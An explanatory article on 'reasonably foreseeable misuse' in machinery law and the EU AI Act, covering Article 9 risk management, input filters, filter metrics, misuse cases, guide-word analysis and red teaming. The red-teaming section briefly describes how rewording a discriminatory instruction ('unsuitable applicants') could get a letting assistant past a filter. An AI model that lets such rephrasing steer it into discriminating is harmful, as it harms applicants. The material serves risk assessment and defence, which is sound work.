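# Reasonably foreseeable misuse in AI risk assessment and what input controls can prevent

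## What reasonably foreseeable misuse means

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is the use of a product in a way that its supplier did not intend but should have expected, given how people ordinarily behave. The idea comes from product safety, where a typical case is workers disabling a machine guard because it slows them down. For example, a metalworker who has to clear a jam ten times in a shift might tape down the switch that stops the machine whenever its hinged cover opens. The manual forbids this, but the machine's designer can still predict that some workers will do it.

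Between 2020 and 2022 the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) surveyed 839 people, most of them workplace-safety professionals, about the companies they knew. On average, they estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 27.2% of machines (17.2% for a particular task only and 10% permanently), according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. The respondents were volunteers and their answers varied widely, so the figure is rough. The reasons they gave are more useful to a designer. Workers usually bypass a safeguard when it slows or blocks a task, most often during troubleshooting and fault clearance, which 63.3% of respondents named. Workers bypass movable guards most often, with 45.4% of respondents reporting that it happens frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less. Much of this misuse follows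 from the machine's design, so a manufacturer can look for it before selling the machine.

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies the same concept to AI systems. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to assess foreseeable misuse. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use, such as recruitment, or is used in a safety-related part of certain regulated products. For the listed uses, the duty starts on 2 December 2027, after a postponement that the law firm Cuatrecasas describes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One of the Act's bans, which has applied since 2 December 2026, already depends on the concept.

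### From machine guards to the AI Act

The definition dates from 1999 or earlier. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in an online technical vocabulary, takes it from the 1999 edition of Guide 51, a manual for people who write safety standards, published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), covers any use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. It addresses suppliers' usual complaint, that customers do not use the product as they should, by advising designers to plan for known behaviour anyway.

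EU machinery law has almost the same wording, in the Machinery Directive of 2006 and the Machinery Regulation of 2023 that succeeds it (available on EUR-Lex). In its guide to the Directive, the European Commission says manufacturers can't be expected to consider every possible misuse, only misuse they could predict from past use of the same or similar machines, accident investigations and knowledge about human behaviour. The Commission repeats a list of examples from ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, including reflexes when something goes wrong, carelessness, pressure to keep a machine running in all circumstances, and "taking the line of least resistance" in a task. For example, a crane operator might not deploy the stabilisers, or two people might work a press built for one. A draft revision of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), still requires manufacturers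 to analyse foreseeable misuse.

In the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, *Article 3* defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in relation to a system's intended purpose. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is what the provider means customers to do with the system, in which setting and under which conditions. The provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation determine this. Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but can result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems".

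Read alone, Article 3(13) is close to circular, because it defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. Recital 65, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, makes the definition clearer by returning to the older test of "readily predictable human behaviour" and tying it to the characteristics and use of the particular system. A provider of a recruitment tool therefore has to consider how recruiters behave, rather than computer users in general.

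The AI Act departs from machinery law in three ways that matter for AI. Under machinery law, the instructions alone determine the intended use, whereas under the AI Act a salesperson's promise can also widen the intended purpose. The AI Act also counts interaction with other systems as a source of misuse, so a provider may have to consider a second program that feeds its system unsuitable data with no person involved. The largest change is in what counts as harm, which Guide 51 defines as injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. Recital 65 of the AI Act adds harm to fundamental rights, which includes discrimination even when nobody is physically injured.

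In 2026 the EU moved back towards the older law for machines that contain AI by shifting machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annexes. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this change exempts such machines from the Act's technical duties for high-risk systems. The manufacturer of an AI-guided press will therefore look mainly to machinery law for rules on misuse, while the provider of a recruitment tool will look to the AI Act.

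### Four kinds of use

An AI office assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents illustrates the range of uses. Such an assistant is not normally high-risk, so the Act's duty to assess misuse would not normally apply, but the distinctions are the same.

**Intended use.** An employee asks the assistant to summarise a long contract and then checks the summary against the text, as the instructions advise.

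**Mistaken or careless misuse.** Another employee, short of time, sends a customer the summary without reading it. The summary includes a payment date that the assistant made up. This is an example of the "line of least resistance" from the machinery list, and the provider should expect many users to take it.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical case of deliberate misuse by a customer: Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with its assistant Copilot, but someone in a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company is what the EU AI Act calls a deployer, an organisation or professional that uses an AI system under its own authority. By changing Copilot's purpose, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the legal duties that follow. Microsoft could still predict the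 misuse just as easily.

Some misuse is not reasonably foreseeable. For example, two employees might agree on a private code in which the order of the bullet points in a shared summary passes a trade secret to a competitor. The provider could not reasonably have expected this from records of past use or ordinary knowledge of office life.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse includes deliberate misuse. The Commission's machinery guide covers predictable misuse "whether intentional or unintentional", and the entry for *reasonably foreseeable misuse* in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS) has a note to the same effect. Writers on AI risk often use "misuse" more narrowly. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) separates accident, misuse and structural risks, and treats "malicious use" as another name for misuse. Under that definition, the employee who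 forwards an unread summary has had an accident, whereas in product-safety terms the employee has misused the product in a way the supplier should have foreseen.

What counts as foreseeable misuse also changes over time. Once a newspaper reports the bullet-point code, or the provider finds it in its own logs, later providers can use that experience to predict misuse. Providers therefore need to reassess what is foreseeable after launch.

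A misuse can be foreseeable even if it is unlikely, prohibited or unintended by the provider. Foreseeability decides whether a misuse enters the assessment at all, and probability then helps decide how much the provider should do about it. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the machinery guide notes that a risk can be serious even at low probability if the injury could be fatal. Prohibited misuse can also be common. In the German survey, 81.4% of respondents said that nobody should tolerate the bypassing of safeguards, yet the same group estimated that it happened on more than a quarter of machines. A ban in the terms of service is therefore weak evidence that customers will comply, and it may even show that the provider had thought of the misuse. A provider can also expect a use that it sincerely opposes, but if it advertises that use, it makes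 it part of the intended purpose.

### The order of protective measures

Under machinery law, manufacturers must address a risk in a set order. They must first design the hazard out or reduce it, for example by replacing a flammable hydraulic fluid with one that does not burn. They then add safeguards, such as fixed guards or light curtains, against the risks that remain. Only then may they use warnings, training requirements and instructions to address the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all protective measures. Under the Commission's guide, a manufacturer has to exhaust the possibilities of each step before relying on the next. For misuse, the guide gives the example of a device that keeps a machine from operating until its stabilisers are in position.

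ISO/IEC recommend this order because protection built into the product is likely to keep working, whereas even good guards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. The Machinery Regulation accordingly requires guards that are not easy to bypass. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, the regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders.

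AI measures fit the same order, though less neatly. The clearest case of safer design is limiting capabilities. If a photo editor is built without the ability to alter faces, the provider needs no rule against altering them, because no wording of a request can make the editor do it. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, also changes the product itself, but it works more like a guard because the model keeps the capability and a user may reach it by rephrasing. The AI Act requires less here than machinery law might suggest. According to Recital 65, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require providers to give high-risk systems specific additional training, although the recital encourages such training where it is necessary and appropriate.

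Most of the remaining technical measures are safeguards. An input control is any technical limit on what a user can enter or select, such as a removed form field, a blocked term or an input filter. An input filter examines a request and can block it before the system answers. Some input controls come close to safer design. For example, if a provider deletes the age field from a form and the system has no other way to select by age, the user can't turn age selection back on. An output control checks what the system produces before the user receives it, and can catch a harmful image that came from an innocent-looking request. With account monitoring, the provider studies a customer's activity over time and can suspend the account. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single request shows, but often only after some harm has occurred.

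Contract terms and instructions come last. They inform the user and give the provider grounds to act, but they do not physically stop anyone. Their effect depends a good deal on the organisation that receives them. In the German survey, respondents estimated that workers had bypassed safeguards on 33% of machines in companies where managers tolerated the practice at least sometimes, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. This does not prove that the managers caused the difference, but it suggests that a provider's instructions need the support of the deployer's management to be effective.

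### Measuring a filter

A filter can go wrong in two ways, by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. Suppose that users send 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that the filter produces these four outcomes:

| | Filter blocks the request | Filter lets the request through |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Harmful request** | 90 (correct block) | 10 (missed harm) |
| **Harmless request** | 198 (wrong block) | 9,702 (correct pass) |

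Recall is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. (In the AI Act, "recall" means getting a system back from customers or disabling it.) The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.

More than two thirds of the 288 blocked requests were harmless, even though both figures look good, because harmless requests are so much more common. Many filters give each request a score and block everything above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off usually catches more harm but also obstructs more ordinary users. Recall alone is therefore of little use for judging a filter, since one that blocks everything has a recall of 100%. Both measures can also be calculated only if someone can first sort the test requests into harmful and harmless ones.

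That sorting is usually possible with a machine because the hazardous act is physical and can be detected, as when a light curtain detects a hand entering a press. Discriminatory repurposing means using a tool made for another purpose to single out people or treat them worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex, age or ethnic origin. It may become apparent only in a later decision about a person. For example, an employer can ask an assistant for a neutral summary of each applicant's career and then reject everyone over fifty, and the request will look the same as a fair employer's.

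## The EU duty to assess misuse of high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems will have to run a documented process, called a risk management system, to look for risks, including foreseeable misuse, before they sell a product and for as long as customers use it. The AI Act does not require providers to recognise every misuse at the moment a user types a request. The rules are in *Article 9* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, which includes the 2026 amendments.

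High-risk systems must also meet requirements on data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Schuett, who analysed the 2021 proposal for the Act, described Article 9 as a backup to these requirements. Some risks will remain even if a provider meets all the others, and Article 9 requires the provider to find these risks and reduce them to an acceptable level.

Scoring exam essays is one of the Act's high-risk uses. A company that sells software for this might instruct teachers to read each essay before confirming the software's score. A teacher with 120 essays to mark by Monday will probably confirm some scores without reading the essays. If the software tends to underrate essays by pupils writing in their second language, those pupils will get lower marks than they deserve and nobody will notice.

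### The steps of Article 9

The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use it as intended. For the essay software, these include the lower scores for second-language writers, which may sway even a teacher who reads every essay.

The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks, and at this step the Act also requires it to consider foreseeable misuse. The company would have to work out how often teachers are likely to confirm scores without reading them and how much harm would follow. Article 9 does not prescribe a method for predicting such behaviour. The next section describes experiments on it.

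After launch, the provider evaluates any other risks that appear in its post-market monitoring data, which covers how the product performs in real use. The essay software's logs might show that teachers typically spend four seconds on an essay before confirming the score. The company would then have evidence of a misuse it had only guessed at.

The provider must also adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures, in an order close to that of machinery law. It must first change the design as far as is technically feasible, then add mitigation and control measures where appropriate, and then give deployers information and any appropriate training. When choosing these measures, it must consider the knowledge and experience it can expect from the deployer and the setting in which people will probably use the system. For example, a company that sells to understaffed schools can't assume that teachers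 will have plenty of time to check the system's output.

Measures can also conflict. For example, detailed logs make hurried marking easier to detect but record more about teachers and pupils. Article 9 therefore requires providers to consider the combined effect of the Act's requirements and to find an appropriate balance in meeting them.

The measures must reduce the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, to a level the provider judges acceptable. The provider must judge both because several risks that are tolerable separately may be unacceptable together.

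Finally, the provider tests the system before putting it on the market, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It does this to find the most suitable measures and to check that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Article 9 does not expressly require tests under conditions of misuse, so the essay software could meet its thresholds with careful teachers and still do badly with hurried ones. To find out which measure works on hurried teachers, the provider has to test for that too, and the duty to test for suitable measures arguably requires it.

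### Instructions and human oversight

Two related duties expressly mention foreseeable misuse. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, they must also say how well the system performs for particular groups. The essay company would have to warn schools about unread scores and, most likely, give its accuracy figures for second-language writers. A line asking customers to use the product responsibly would hardly meet the requirement that instructions be complete and clear.

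According to Recital 65, the purpose is to make the deployer aware of these circumstances so that it can take them into account. This works best against careless misuse, since a school that wants to keep certain pupils out of its advanced classes could learn from the same warning that the software would help it do so.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, also requires human oversight to aim to prevent or minimise the risks of foreseeable misuse, especially those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

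In the essay example, however, the teacher is the overseer, and the misuse is the teacher's failure to oversee. Discriminatory repurposing poses a greater difficulty, because the person who can override an unfair result may be the person who wants it. A second reviewer could help. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 has no such rule for schools or employers.

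### Must providers reduce the risks of misuse?

A drafting problem in Article 9 makes it unclear whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse or only assess them. Providers must estimate the risks of misuse, but the requirement to adopt measures refers to the risks identified in an earlier step, which covers only intended use. The table sets out the relevant provisions.

| Provision | What the provider must do | Does it cover foreseeable misuse? |
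|---|---|---|
| Article 9(2)(a) | Identify and analyse risks | No, only intended use |
| Article 9(2)(b) | Estimate and evaluate risks | Yes |
| Article 9(2)(c) | Evaluate other risks found in post-market data | Not expressly |
| Article 9(2)(d) | Adopt measures | Only measures for risks identified under 9(2)(a) |
| Article 9(5), opening sentence | Judge whether residual risk is acceptable | Not expressly |
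| Article 9(5)(a) | Eliminate or reduce risks through design | Apparently, since it refers to all of 9(2) |
| Article 13(3)(b)(iii) | Describe risks in the instructions | Yes |
| Article 14(2) | Make human oversight possible | Yes |

The Commission's 2021 proposal was clearer on residual risk. It required residual risks to be acceptable provided that customers used the system as intended "or under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse" (quoted in Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*). The final residual-risk test omits those words.

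On a narrow reading, the omission means that Article 9 requires a provider to adopt measures only against the risks of intended use. The provider must still estimate the risks of misuse, describe them in the instructions and make human oversight possible. This reading follows the literal wording of Article 9(2)(d) and explains why the legislators removed misuse from the residual-risk test.

On a broad reading, the provider must also reduce the risks of misuse. Article 9(5)(a) requires it to eliminate or reduce risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2". Article 9(2)(a) covers identifying and analysing risks, while evaluation first appears in Article 9(2)(b), which adds misuse. If the duty to reduce risks covered only Article 9(2)(a), the word "evaluated" would add little.

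Two other provisions support the broad reading. Recital 65 describes a process in which the provider mitigates risks in light of both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The recital's limit on extra training, mentioned earlier, would be pointless if providers had no duty to take measures against misuse. A recital cannot override an article's wording, but it can help settle which of two possible meanings is right. Under Article 14(2), human oversight addresses the misuse risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which suggests that those requirements should already have reduced them.

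The broad reading is stronger because it gives every provision an effect, but it requires treating the reference in Article 9(2)(d) as a drafting error. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question authoritatively.

Under the narrow reading, the essay company would have to estimate how often teachers confirm scores without reading them, include a warning in the instructions and provide some means of oversight. Under the broad reading, it would also have to reduce the misuse through design where feasible, for example through an input control such as removing a button that confirms a whole class's scores at once. Article 14 might lead to the same change, because the provider can build oversight into the product. The choice of reading matters more when the overseer is the one misusing the system, because a better view of the scores would not restrain someone who intends to discriminate.

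### Risks that the provider cannot address

Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. This wording comes from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that the Council also wanted to limit risk management to the risks "most likely to occur". The final Act omits that limit, which would have excluded rare misuse with severe consequences.

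Most careless misuse falls within the duty, because a provider can usually make it harder or warn against it. Deliberate misuse is more difficult to classify. Suppose a head teacher copies the essay scores into a spreadsheet and uses them as an excuse to keep pupils from one neighbourhood out of advanced classes. The software has received ordinary essays and produced ordinary scores, and a warning is unlikely to change the head teacher's mind. The company could argue that neither design nor information can reasonably address this risk. But if the software exports each score with the pupil's home address, that argument would be much weaker, because the company could remove the address.

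A provider also can't know whether it could reasonably address a risk until it has looked at that risk. Article 9(3) is therefore a better reason to stop work on a misuse than to never consider it.

Article 9 applies less clearly to measures outside the product, such as contract terms and account suspensions, which are not obviously "design" or "technical information". A provider might claim that the article does not cover a misuse that it could stop only by suspending a customer. That claim would be harder to make if the provider could build monitoring into the system, since that would be a matter of design. Article 9(5)(b) also refers to "mitigation and control measures" without saying that they must be part of the software.

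### Where misuse ends and intended purpose begins

All these duties apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. A general writing assistant that corrects grammar and suggests improvements is not high-risk, but a teacher can paste in a pupil's essay and ask for a mark. The provider has to meet all the requirements for a high-risk system if marking is part of the assistant's intended purpose, but not if marking is misuse.

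Under paragraphs 10 to 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers should describe a system's intended use and functions unambiguously. For general-purpose systems and others with several purposes, the Commission looks at all the provider's materials together, including its contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If these present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

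A disclaimer doesn't help if the provider's other materials contradict it. The writing assistant's terms of service might forbid marking exams while the company's website shows a teacher using it to mark exam essays. Under the draft, the assistant would be high-risk despite its terms, because the provider promotes the use that its terms exclude. To keep marking outside the intended purpose, the provider would have to state the limit clearly and concretely in all its materials.

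Article 3(12) of the Act bases a system's intended purpose on what the provider says about it. Under the draft, a foreseeable use can also count as intended because the provider failed to exclude it. This discourages providers from marketing a system for every use and then calling any harmful use a misuse.

It also has an odd result when a company clearly and consistently excludes marking. Marking then counts as misuse, the assistant is not high-risk, and Article 9 does not require the company to assess that misuse, even though teachers may go on marking with the assistant. The Act's general duty to assess misuse therefore applies to specialised essay software but not to a cheaper general tool that teachers may be more likely to misuse. The new prohibition in Article 5, which a later section covers, applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it does not have this gap.

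### Customers who become providers

The Act addresses part of this gap by moving responsibility to the customer. Under *Article 25* in the European Commission's edition, a deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A school that sets up the writing assistant to mark exams could therefore take on a provider's duties, including risk management, like the company in the earlier Copilot example.

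The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it normally has to help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

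The original provider has no duty to cooperate or hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A school that ignores this ban would have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to meet them. In practice it could hardly comply, so the exception is a legal deterrent for schools that know the rule, but it does little to stop a teacher who doesn't know it from pasting in an essay.

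It is also unclear when a customer has changed a system's intended purpose, because the Act defines that purpose by what the provider says. A school that issues a marking policy and connects the assistant to its exam records has arguably set a new purpose, while a teacher who asks for a single mark may only have misused the tool. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Article 25 also leaves the original provider responsible for some repurposed systems. Its rule on changing the intended purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If a school uses scores from the unmodified specialised essay software to choose which applicants to admit, the school would seem to remain a deployer. The software company then can't rely on Article 25 to pass on its duties, and should include this use in its assessment if it is foreseeable.

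### How much risk reduction is enough

The Act requires residual risk to be acceptable but does not specify how a provider should decide what is acceptable. The 2021 proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable if regulators applied it literally, because a provider can almost always add another measure.

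Their evidence comes from medical devices. EU law on devices also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, and in 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that allowed manufacturers to consider costs. The revised European version ruled this out. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported that it was unclear when manufacturers could stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document, so a rule meant to be strict encouraged companies to hide their reasoning.

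Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer a reasonableness test based on negligence law. It weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h, for example, would prevent accidents but would be unreasonable because it would make driving much less useful. They suggest that Europe could adopt the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard, which excuses a provider from taking a measure only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

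Invented figures for the essay software show how the tests differ. Suppose that schools score 50,000 essays a year and that teachers confirm 2% of them, or 1,000 essays, unread. If 5% of those have an error that a careful reader would have corrected, 50 pupils receive a wrong mark. The company could hide each score until the teacher has scrolled through the essay. Assume that this prevents 40 of the 50 wrong marks but adds 20 seconds to every essay:

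- Extra time: 50,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 278 hours a year
- Time per wrong mark prevented: 278 ÷ 40 ≈ 7 hours

If the company had to reduce risk as far as possible, it would have to make the change however many hours of teachers' time it took. Under a simple cost-benefit test, it would do so only if preventing a wrong mark was worth more than seven hours of that time, ignoring development costs. Under ALARP, it would have to make the change unless seven hours was grossly disproportionate to the harm, which is hard to argue when an exam mark can decide a university place.

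The calculation also counts all wrong marks equally. If 35 of the 40 pupils are writing in their second language, the harm includes unequal treatment of a group, which hours of work do not measure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that decisions about risks to rights are partly political and moral, and that commercial providers have an incentive to resolve doubts in ways that lower their costs. They also concede that "as far as possible" sends a useful signal to careless companies. They propose weighting the test towards precaution and involving regulators and affected people in setting it. They doubt that technical standards bodies, which consist largely of industry insiders, have the expertise or legitimacy to set it alone.

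The final Act's wording gives some support to both sides. It replaced "as far as possible" with the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible", and it kept the Council's word "reasonably" in Article 9(3). Supporters of weighing costs can also cite the references to "appropriate" measures and an "appropriate balance". But a measure can be technically feasible without being affordable, and the final text omits the Parliament's proposals that residual risks be "reasonably" judged acceptable and that providers weigh measures against a system's benefits. The Parliament's proposal to involve experts and outside stakeholders appears only in Recital 65, and only "when relevant".

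Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the final text as a combination of precaution and proportionality that comes close to the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) standard. That reading fits foreseeable misuse fairly well. Many useful measures, such as removing a button or a data field, cost little, so a provider would struggle to show that they are grossly disproportionate. The provider also would not have to make a product nearly useless to honest customers to stop a rare abuse.

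### Dates, guidance and standards

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Their stated reasons include delays in preparing the technical standards and setting up the national authorities.

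The European Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026 for public feedback. The draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans further guidelines on how to meet the requirements. The guidelines will not be binding even in final form, but they show providers how the Commission would interpret an advertisement that contradicts the terms of service.

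The harmonised European standards, which CEN and CENELEC are mainly responsible for writing, will have more legal weight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The standards, which are to cover risk management, were still delayed when the EU agreed the postponement in June 2026. A standard can set out how to record and compare the risks of misuse, but it is unlikely to set the number of wrong marks that is acceptable in a particular exam. In the meantime, the *Risk management guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers some general help and includes a chapter on proportionality. The Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

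Some systems will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the Act's cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. In 2031, a private school could therefore still buy essay software whose provider has never had to assess how teachers might misuse it.

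## Experiments in predicting misuse before release

Providers can look for the misuse that Article 9 requires them to assess by writing out how particular people might abuse the product, working through its normal operation step by step, paying people to attack it, consulting groups it might harm, or looking up what has gone wrong with similar products. Researchers have also built software that uses language models to list possible uses and harms.

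Experiments on this software mostly measure whether people find its suggestions relevant or useful. Researchers have hardly tested whether the predicted misuse later happens. More broadly, Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) note in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* that AI risk assessment methods are often theoretical or confined to one field and lack thorough testing in different organisations.

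### Misuse cases

A misuse case briefly describes one way someone could misuse a product. It includes the actor, their goal, what they do with the product and the harm that follows. The method comes from software engineering, where developers also call these descriptions "abuse cases". *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) cites a web-security guide to abuse cases as an example of how detailed guidance on AI risk should be.

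Suppose a company sells an assistant to landlords and letting agents. It reads emails from people who want to rent a flat, summarises them and drafts replies. The development team first writes down this intended purpose. It then lists everyone who might use the assistant and asks what each of them might want from it that the company does not intend. Four of the resulting misuse cases might look like this:

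| Actor | Goal | Action | Harm | Can the provider recognise it in the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried agent | Clear the inbox | Sends drafts without reading them | An applicant hears, wrongly, that a flat has gone | No, the emails are ordinary |
| Landlord who wants no foreign tenants | Save time on rejections | Tells the assistant to skip anyone with a foreign name | Ethnic discrimination | Usually, because the instruction reveals the aim |
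| A more careful landlord with the same wish | Hide the reason | Asks for ordinary summaries and rejects people by name | Ethnic discrimination | No, a fair landlord would ask for the same summaries |
| Fraudster | Collect deposits | Drafts replies about a flat that belongs to someone else | Applicants lose money | No, a real agent would make the same request |

The team then estimates how likely and how serious each case is and looks for a measure against it. An input filter could catch the blunt landlord. For the careful one, the company could leave names out of the summaries until the landlord has offered a viewing, although an applicant's employer or writing style might still indicate ethnic origin. To stop the fraudster, the company could check that customers have the right to let a flat before giving them access to the assistant. The hurried agent might read more if the assistant showed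 each draft beside the email it answers.

Completing the table requires knowing what the product is for. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, point out that lists of AI risks and standard model tests do not tell a team which risks matter for a particular use. A model that invents facts may be harmless in a brainstorming session but dangerous when it summarises a contract. It also helps to record the conditions a harm requires, following the method in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023). The fraud, for example, requires an account that anyone can open without proof of identity, which suggests requiring that proof as a remedy.

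A team can only write misuse cases about people and motives it thinks of, which is the method's main weakness. If nobody on the team has ever had trouble renting a flat, the team may leave both landlords out of the table.

### Guide words

Guide-word analysis depends less on imagining a particular bad actor. Chemical engineers use it in hazard and operability studies, in which a team divides a plant's normal operation into steps and applies a fixed set of words to each step. The words include "no", "more", "less", "part of", "late" and "other than". If a pipe carries coolant to a reactor, for example, the team uses "no" to ask what could stop the flow and what would happen to the reactor.

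The same words work on the letting assistant. One step in its normal operation is that every applicant receives a reply:

- **Part of:** only some applicants receive a reply. The team asks who might want this, and arrives at the landlords in the table.
- **Late:** some applicants receive a reply after the flat has gone. A landlord could have the assistant draft every reply promptly and then hold back the ones to foreign applicants. Nobody receives a refusal, and the assistant has treated everyone alike.
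- **Other than:** the assistant processes something other than enquiries. A landlord could paste in messages from existing tenants to find out who is organising complaints about repairs.

The delayed reply is a form of discrimination that the table missed, and no input filter could detect it. The company might find it by comparing when the assistant drafts replies with when customers send those replies. Guide words also produce many meaningless or harmless combinations that the team has to spend time discarding. They help the team think of what might go differently but not why anyone would want it, which misuse cases can help explain.

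Other methods from engineering suit AI less well. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, criticises the use of failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how individual parts of a machine break down. The method suits hardware because parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often, but software failures come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Khlaaf also argues that safety has to cover harm from a system that works exactly as intended, as the assistant in the letting example does for both the fraudster and the careful landlord.

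Khlaaf recommends that developers first define the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate, as makers of self-driving vehicles do. Without such limits, a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risks. Guide words are hard to apply to such a model for the same reason, since they depend on a description of the system's normal operation. A team can write one for a letting assistant, but hardly for a chatbot that answers questions about anything.

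### Red teams, affected groups and past incidents

Red teaming means having people try to misuse a system. It shows whether a misuse is possible and often uncovers methods that the developers had not considered. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance for developers of general-purpose models, recommends giving the team a clear goal and a measure of success. The team should be independent of the developer and know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. If the team has less time or expertise than real attackers, the developer should compensate by making the task easier, for example by giving the team more access to the model.

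A red team could show that the letting assistant follows an instruction to skip applicants with foreign names when the landlord calls them "unsuitable applicants", but not how many landlords would try this. Red teaming is also a poor way to study careless misuse, because red teamers pay close attention and a hurried letting agent does not. The company would learn more about careless misuse by watching ordinary customers on a busy day.

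Affected groups may know of misuse that neither engineers nor attackers would think of. A tenants' association, for instance, might already have heard about landlords who delay their replies. CDT and Data & Society, two US non-profits that study the social effects of technology, recommend that developers consult social scientists, advocacy groups and likely targets of misuse from the planning stage onwards. These consultations can also reveal harm caused by the protective measures themselves. The two organisations note that automated filters for training data often remove a disproportionate share of images of LGBTQ+ people. A tool for detecting sexualised fakes could also work poorly for LGBTQ+ people if its developers do not check for this.

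Incident records show what people have already done with similar products. The best-known collections are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incident monitor and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. They depend on public reports, so they contain only the cases that somebody noticed and thought worth reporting. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges this bias.

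Incident databases also differ widely in coverage. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. A provider that searched only one database when assessing a children's product could therefore miss most of the relevant cases.

### Software that suggests misuse

Several research tools are designed to make predicting misuse faster. In AHA! (2023), language models or paid online workers read short scenarios in which an AI system causes problems and describe how these might harm different people. ExploreGen (2024) uses a language model to generate possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the AI Act's risk levels. Both produce ideas for a team to consider, but neither can predict how often a misuse will occur.

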